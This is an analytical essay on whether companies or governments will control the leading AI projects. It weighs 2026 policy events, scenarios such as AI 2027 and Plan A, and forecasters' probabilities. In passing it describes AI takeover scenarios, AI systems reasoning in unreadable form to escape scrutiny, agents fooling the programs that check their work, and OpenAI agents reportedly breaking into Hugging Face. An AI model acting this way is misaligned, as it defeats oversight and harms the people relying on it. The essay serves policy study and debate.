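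Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the committees meet by that January date. None of these deadlines had passed by 4 December, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them.

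Under the Accord, a committee of each company's own board reviews whether the company has kept its promises. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has a different role: officials sit beside the executives and vote on whether to use a model. The Accord's committee gives the board information it may have lacked, but the same people still decide whether to train, use or pause a model.

Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy and talks to companies and the public, not an operational body. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its other leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities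 and on what the federal government should do.

By 16 October the task force had adopted its charter (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and had told the labs to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the line "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." If companies comply, officials will depend a little less on what managers choose to tell them. That dependence is one of the government's main weaknesses in *AI 2027*.

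Choosing Clayton, a spy chief, fits the forecast that AI would become a national security matter. But his stated priority doesn't suggest a government takeover of the leading companies. In early October he said, "The risk of not being first is high," and an official who believes that has a reason to avoid anything that slows those companies down.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, with an emphasis on foreign agents, criminals and fraud. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that its purposes include protecting American AI technology and supporting innovation. These duties don't give prosecutors control over what a lab trains, but prosecutors will also write guidance on how to judge companies' compliance measures, which could give a company's promises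 some legal weight.

### Talks with China

In late September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Days later, on 29 September, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI.

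Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would use the dialogue to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips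 to China.

Plan A does not predict a joint regime before the late 2020s, so the absence of one now is not evidence against the scenario. The mood of the talks resembles the one in which the scenario's deal begins, with both leaders saying publicly that they worry about losing control. But the talks include none of the deal's mechanisms. Neither side has accepted a limit on what companies may train or let inspectors count its chips, and a spoken promise about military decisions is nearly impossible to verify.

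### Early steps, or companies still in charge

| Event in 2026 | Question it bears on | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Whose orders do the AI systems follow? | No. Anthropic kept its limits and lost defence work |
| Talk of government shares in AI labs | Who owns the company? | Not so far |
| Huang's return to Nvidia | Who can replace the managers? | Partly, at a supplier: the White House had influence over the board |
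| The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Who decides whether to train, use or pause? | No. The managers decided |
| The White House Accord | Who decides whether to train, use or pause? | No, though boards and auditors should learn more |
| The Super Intelligence Force | None directly | No, though officials should learn more |
| The US–China dialogue | Whose orders do the AI systems follow? | No written commitment |

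Forecasters who expect state control can reasonably say that the government's role in 2026 is consistent with their predictions. In *AI 2027*, the government only signs a slow-moving contract with OpenBrain that year, and Cheng's *Soft Nationalization* predicts that officials will accumulate small powers long before they consider ownership. Washington has moved sooner than these works predicted. AI has advanced more slowly than in *AI 2027*, yet officials have already threatened a lab with the DPA, cut it off from defence work, discussed taking shares in it and told the whole industry to report its accidents.

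This reading doesn't fit what officials wanted. Forecasters expect governments to intervene because AI is speeding up its own development and governments want to direct it. The Department of War wanted a finished product without restrictions, and when it couldn't get one, it turned to other suppliers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Trump presenting government shares as a "partnership in this revolution". None of these events gave an official the power to choose what a lab trains next, or put soldiers or intelligence officers in charge of its weights.

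The evidence that companies still make the important decisions is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves to pause, the Accord leaves checking to company boards and the auditors they hire, and Anthropic kept its restrictions under about as much pressure as a government can apply short of compulsion. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is further evidence of company control if Anthropic acted alone, but if officials ordered it, they made the kind of decision that defines control.

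Even so, company control looks less secure than it did at the start of 2026. The president has shown that he will act against a leading lab and that he can take government stakes in large companies without Congress. Cheng thought a government-led consolidation unlikely, partly because companies and shareholders would resist it fiercely, but Intel's chief executive agreed to a government stake within days. The labs' leaders may be willing too, if the reports about Altman's 5% are right.

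The Super Intelligence Force could ask for more in its report, due in February 2027. Its charter limits it to strengthening the government's response under existing legal powers, but those already include the Defense Production Act and at least one supply-chain law that an appeals court has let the Pentagon use against an American lab.

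## The assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement over who will control the leading project is about the circumstances in which a government would have to act. The five most important assumptions are about how fast research speeds up compared with how fast governments act, how much officials can see, how far ahead the leader is and how many rivals it has, how capable and well-meaning the government is, and whether superintelligence arrives as one decisive system.

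Most takeoff scenarios assume that AI will change society quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity.

| Work | Research speed against government speed | What officials can see | The leader's advantage | The government | One decisive system? |
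|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Takeoff by 2028 or 2029; the state reacts late but forcefully | Enough to alarm them in time | The labs merge, so the lead over China is what counts | Flawed, but safer than a startup | Yes, by 2030 |
| *AI 2027* | Takeoff within a year; officials fall behind | Mostly what OpenBrain shows them | Three to nine months | Reluctant to interfere | Yes, by December 2027 |
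| The sequel with closer rivals | The same | Results of official tests | One month, over two strong rivals | Somewhat more competent | No, several systems bargain |
| *A History of the Future* | Slow, because experiments are expensive | Most products, but not every internal model | Three labs, none dominant | Good at spotting threats to its power | No |
| Plan A | Governments slow research to a pace they can follow | Almost all research | Many companies in several countries catch up | Wise in America, by stipulation | Not before 2040, and with many owners |
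| *AI as Normal Technology* | Adoption takes decades, so law can keep up | What ordinary reporting and audits reveal | A lead decides little | Needs no special wisdom | No |

### Nine years of research in eight months

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 in February 2027, and the government sets up the Oversight Committee in October. The scenario gives a research multiplier for some of the months in between. If we assume each multiplier stays constant until the next one is given, we can roughly estimate OpenBrain's total algorithmic progress while the government decides how to respond.

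| Month in 2027 | Multiplier | Running total, in months at the human pace | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 | 3 | Hears about Agent-2 and adds security terms |
| March | 4 | 7 | Helps guard the weights |
| April | 4 | 11 | The same |
| May | 4 | 15 | Requires security clearances |
| June | 10 | 25 | Nothing new |
| July | 10 | 35 | Declines to slow OpenBrain down |
| August | 25 | 60 | Wiretaps employees and plans for the DPA |
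| September | 50 | 110 | Nothing new |

OpenBrain makes 110 months of progress in total, or just over nine years' worth. More than two-thirds of it comes in August and September. At the end of May, after four months of briefings and new contract terms, OpenBrain has made only 15 months of progress, and a president could reasonably think he was keeping up.

The calculation is crude. If the multiplier rises steadily between the stated dates instead of jumping, the total is nearly 150 months. But the multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which is half of overall progress. If compute grows at its usual speed, the eight months produce about five years (59 months) of overall progress. Diminishing returns also arrive sooner, so a line of research that would have run out of good ideas after nine years runs out by October. In the scenario, OpenBrain does approach the limits of Agent-4's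 design.

The administration gets a good deal done in eight months, which isn't slow for a government, but it falls behind because it doesn't speed up with the research.

By the scenario's own estimate, takeoff could be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the eight months would become 40, and the events of October 2027 would happen in June 2030. That is almost as long as the Manhattan Project took from the start of the full effort in December 1941 to the first test in July 1945. The 40 months would include a presidential election and at least two annual budgets, and would be long enough to build the equipment for inspecting data centres.

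The government might instead keep to its original schedule and form the committee eight months after the first briefing. By then OpenBrain would have made only as much progress as it makes in about seven weeks of the original story. Agent-3 would barely exist, the multiplier would be about 4, and human engineers would still understand most of the work, so the committee would have much more to control.

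Weaker AI assistance alone probably wouldn't make takeoff this slow. Making 110 months of progress in 40 months requires an average multiplier of only 2.75, slightly less than Agent-2 provides at the start of 2027. So either AI never speeds up research much more than that, or each step towards superintelligence takes much more research than the scenario assumes.

Several depictions become more plausible with 40 months. Cheng's soft nationalisation, which builds up over two to five years, would have time to work. Congress could fund Aschenbrenner's project, and the government could build the secure site before it needed one. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres before either had superintelligence. Company control might also last, but only on its merits, because officials would have had time to replace it.

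If takeoff is five times faster, the whole period shrinks to seven weeks. The government couldn't merge companies or negotiate a treaty in that time, and might only manage to order a shutdown. The managers would probably stay in charge until their AI systems either took over or turned out to be trustworthy.

### What officials can see

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides most of what outsiders learn about its models. For example, it has agreed to let Britain's AI safety institute see models before deployment, but the agreement counts only releases to outsiders as deployment. The British government therefore knows nothing about the models that matter in the scenario, which are the ones OpenBrain uses internally.

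If American officials saw the safety team's test results as they came in, and nothing else changed, they would learn about the evidence against Agent-4 in September rather than from a newspaper in October. That month matters because September accounts for 50 of the 110 months. A joint committee would probably form sooner and face a less entrenched system, although it could still vote to continue.

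Even officials with good access may not recognise the significance of what they see. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, asked forecasters and policy experts how likely a government-led AI project was. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives as one reason for doubt that a tenfold speed-up in AI research doesn't attract attention. A nuclear test is obvious, but a company whose research is going ten times faster looks much the same from outside.

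The company may not be able to see much either. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in text in spring 2027 and start using long strings of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* accepts that this might not happen. If the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and *AI 2027* says its story would be more optimistic.

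The form of control depends on who can read the AI systems' reasoning. If only the company's managers can, they can fix problems before officials hear of them, and company control becomes more secure. If officials can read it too, they need the managers less and can supervise the company or take it over. A joint regime like Plan A's would also require foreign governments and the public to see the reasoning, because each country has to check the other's companies.

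Wider access would also restrain the government. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, in a podcast recorded in August 2026, that the Supreme Court could hardly judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it didn't know how the systems had been trained or what they had been told to do. Published research would also make it easier to notice when officials punish one company for something they let another do. An administration therefore has a reason to prefer private briefings to openness, even if it wants to know more itself.

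### The size of the lead

The same lead in months represents more progress as research accelerates. Suppose a rival follows OpenBrain's path three months behind. At the start of September 2027, it is where OpenBrain was at the start of June, so it lacks the progress OpenBrain made in June, July and August. That progress would take 45 months, or nearly four years, at the human pace. A rival one month behind lacks 25 months of progress at that pace. A race that looks close may therefore have a clear leader during takeoff.

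This helps explain the dispute between Max Harms, who expects no American company to be clearly ahead, and *AI 2027*. Both could be right, because several companies could be within weeks of each other and still have very different systems. But the calculation assumes that the rival stays the same number of months behind. The rival could catch up by stealing or copying ideas, or fall further behind because its weaker systems help less with research.

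With OpenBrain three to nine months ahead, a president has one company to deal with. He can leave it alone or put officials on its committee, but he can't easily threaten to replace it. If the lead were only a few weeks and everything else stayed the same, he would have alternatives and could favour the company he trusts most, as in the sequel. To control the whole frontier, he would need either rules for all of the companies or a merger, because a committee inside one company wouldn't cover the others.

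More rivals don't necessarily make power less concentrated. Kokotajlo argues on Lawfare that several leading companies in a single country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because its government could nationalise them all. He therefore wants leading projects in several countries. His argument is a good answer to people who rely on competition between American companies to restrain a president, although five companies would be harder to take over than one.

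Kokotajlo estimates the lead over China at about six months. A country that slows down without a deal can stay ahead only if it gives up less than its lead, so a six-month lead allows at most a few months of extra safety work. A larger lead would make it easier to pause without China's agreement, whether a company or a committee controls the project. With no lead, the choice is mostly between racing, sabotage and a deal.

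### A government that makes good choices

Plan A assumes that American leaders make the right decisions. Kokotajlo described this premise to Lawfare as deliberately a bit optimistic. A reader can test how much the scenario depends on it by imagining a different president and keeping everything else the same.

The AI Futures Project's alternatives to Plan A start from the same decision, which the president faces in 2029. In Plan D, the United States races at close to full speed. In Plan C, the leading lab uses some of its lead to work on safety. In Plan B, the government also slows China down against its will, with measures ranging from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

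*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for a Japanese consultancy, describes how the worse plans unfold. In Plan B, the US president merges the major labs' staff, compute and algorithms into one project that he ultimately controls. Other countries ask how they can check what the project is doing, but get no satisfactory answer because the US won't admit foreign inspectors. By 2031, after cyberattacks and physical sabotage, the president has to choose between handing control to the AI systems and escalating towards war.

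In Plan C the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives and foreign governments. The talks with China fail over inspections. The leading lab reluctantly pauses, and its competitors catch up. The companies persuade the president that they can devote 20% of their compute to safety and still outpace China. The companies then resume automating AI research.

A capable government that wants power or victory for itself can run a national project, which might look like Plan B. A government that means well but can't get an agreement leaves the companies in charge, as in Plan C. Reaching a joint regime probably takes both capability and good intentions, which is difficult for an administration that also has to win elections.

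The participants in the IAPS workshop thought that a government with little expertise would prefer to leave development to private companies, or at least use less coercive arrangements that let it draw on their staff. Such a government may therefore use contracts more often, and takeovers less often, than a more capable government whose leaders are equally worried.

In the scenario, almost nothing important happens in American regulation before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this may have been a mistake, and he now thinks the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it already had a good version of the rules in place at home. Starting with domestic laws that voters want anyway would require less wisdom from a president all at once, but it would also give companies longer to resist.

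### Whether one system decides everything

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can become very capable, but deny that this capability turns quickly into power. New methods have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around the motors. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption is slower still.

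On this view, the company with the best model has a valuable product but can't use it to overpower a government, so the company and its competitors can stay in private hands under ordinary law. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it would be harmful to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power and make society more fragile. By their reasoning, a merged national project would do more harm than it prevented. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

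A defender of *AI 2027* can reply that an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt its systems. It can use them on its own research, where it is willing to use them and already has all the data. This seems right about research, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent a takeoff inside a lab. But the company would still need factories, weapons or a great many users before a better model gave it power over a state. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems get these partly because the government hands them over.

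The evidence on AI's ability to do research is mixed. In the Lawfare interview, host Kevin Frazier raised work by Kapoor and others that found AI wasn't yet good at coming up with original research ideas. Kokotajlo answered that *AI 2027* doesn't have AI doing this until mid-2027, so its absence in mid-2026 doesn't mean much. This reply is reasonable and gives both sides a prediction they can check fairly soon.

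"Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations, denies the assumption in a different way. In its scenario, developers run short of useful data, AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work, and models still make basic reasoning mistakes in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could keep improving and still take decades to transform society, whereas "Plateau" requires AI to stop improving. That claim is easier to refute, and the scenario's near-term details already look dated. By August 2026, Frazier was describing AI as solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics one after another.

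Even if no decisive system is coming, who will control AI remains an open question, because governments act on what they believe. A president who wrongly expected superintelligence could still merge the labs, and China could still respond. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the merger would be a serious mistake, and the combined project would still exist after the forecast had proved wrong.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others from the *AI 2027* side on where they agreed. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until much stronger general systems existed, but thought such systems would not be normal if companies built and used them soon. Both sides thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should learn to detect one. They still disagree, largely about whether these stronger systems are near.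 A government can therefore improve its own testing and require companies to report on their research without deciding which side is right.

### The probabilities forecasters have stated

Most scenarios don't include an estimate of how likely their form of control is. The probabilities forecasters have given are mostly for a government project or Plan A.

| Source and date | Event | Estimate | Condition |
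|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS workshop, 2025 | A US government-led project builds and acquires the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold | 34% (90% interval 11–61%) | Someone in the US develops it first, by the end of 2035 |
| IAPS workshop, 2025 | The government nationalises the company midway | 4% | The same |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform, as IAPS cited it in 2025 | A "government project" develops "transformative AI" | 13% | IAPS gives none |
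| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Plan A or something like it happens | 5–20% | None |
| Five AI Futures authors, as Hamamoto reported in October 2026 | Plan A happens | 3–15% | None |
| The same | Plan B happens | 8–15% | None |
| The same | Plan D happens | 25–50% | None |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Total catastrophe | About 15% | Plan A happens |

The IAPS workshop is the most careful attempt to forecast government control. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy gave estimates, saw each other's reasons, discussed them and answered again. On average, the experts put the chance of government control at 40% and the forecasters put it at 28%. Participants thought the most likely kind of government project was a consortium of several labs, at 14%, followed by a contract with one company, at 9%. They gave legal compulsion only 3%. If the government did lead, they saw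 a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would run the project.

The participants also had data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of past AI developments, so the forecast depends heavily on which group advanced AI resembles more. A simple statistical model that weighted every group equally put the chance of government leadership at 59%. The participants thought government leadership was less likely than most of this history would suggest.

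The workshop counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided whether to start and stop training and acquired the finished system. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, when its managers still decide what to train, and the committee takes over four months later. A forecaster who expected exactly those events should therefore have answered 0% to the workshop's question, despite expecting the government to share control by the end of the year. So the 34% is not an estimate of the chance that the government ever takes over.

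The Metaculus figure is lower, but its question uses a different threshold and defines a government project differently, and IAPS doesn't give a matching deadline. The gap between 13% and 34% may reflect differences in wording as much as any disagreement.

The two ranges for Plan A don't necessarily conflict either. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes than the plan itself. Hamamoto's ranges show the lowest and highest answers from five people, so adding them up doesn't give a meaningful total. With Plan C and a version of it that relies on domestic regulation included, the lowest answers total 54% and the highest 125%.

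Plan B's 8–15% is an estimate for a national project combined with sabotage of China, not for a national project in general. A president could merge the labs without sabotaging China, or sabotage China while companies kept running their own projects. IAPS would count a merger without sabotage as government-led if it met the two tests, whereas AI Futures would presumably put it under another plan.

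Forecasts of this kind can also change quickly. According to Frazier, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Only three of the ten points Plan D lost went to Plan A, and the rest presumably went to other ways of slowing down, several of which leave companies in charge.

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that a chief executive takes power. The closest are Eli Lifland's estimates, which Hamamoto also reports, of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Lifland gives Plan D a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 10% chance of a great future. For Plan A, the chances are 72% and 42%. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, then 60% of the Plan D futures that avoid one are still not great, compared with about 42%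 under Plan A.

Dictatorship by a chief executive would mostly fall in that remainder, but so would dictatorship by a president, a devastating war and many milder failures. Lifland says he is very much not confident in the exact numbers. The numbers support the claim that more can go wrong in a race even when people keep control of AI, but they don't show which people would be in control.

### Why agreement between scenarios is weak evidence

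Nearly every takeoff scenario starts with private companies in charge and has the government become more involved. The writers may not have arrived at this pattern independently, since many of them know each other, work together or have read the same few works.

Suppose a scenario writer is twice as likely to put a company in charge if companies really will be in charge than if they won't. Three writers who independently put a company in charge would multiply the odds of that outcome by eight. If all three took the idea from the same wargame, the odds would only double, because the second and third scenarios would add no evidence. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and a reader usually can't tell where.

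*AI 2027*, its sequel and Plan A come closest to being a single source. Four people are named as authors on both *AI 2027* and Plan A, and two of them helped choose the events in the sequel. The author lists understate the overlap. Alexander also wrote some of Plan A, but isn't named as an author, partly so that he could discuss it more freely on Astral Codex Ten. Many people played in the wargames behind *AI 2027* or commented on drafts, and some of them have presumably gone on to advise on or write other scenarios.

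The links extend beyond the team. The Centre for Future Generations consulted its own group of outside experts but also got informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo welcomed *Europe 2031* as clearly inspired by his own scenario. The IAPS workshop used a threshold for advanced AI similar to Aschenbrenner's, and its participants worked in a field where his essay was already well known.

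The overlap is a reason not to count the scenarios as independent evidence, but it isn't a reason to dismiss any of them, since feedback from other writers can catch mistakes. The workshop is slightly reassuring because its participants gave their first estimates before seeing anyone else's and barely changed them after the discussion. They still disagreed a good deal about the overall probability, as one would expect if they were thinking for themselves.

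Differences between related scenarios can be more informative than their similarities. The sequel kept the *AI 2027* timeline but brought the rivals closer, and the president took compute from OpenBrain instead of giving it more. Because the writers shared most of their other assumptions, the change is some evidence of how they think a lead affects control, though not of whether they are right.

The joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor is useful for the opposite reason, because its signatories disagree about how soon AI will transform the world and neither side had much to gain from conceding points to the other. They were looking for common ground, so some agreement was to be expected. But people who expect superintelligence within a few years and people who doubt the whole idea both want governments to be able to detect a secret takeoff, and they are less likely to be repeating one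 another.
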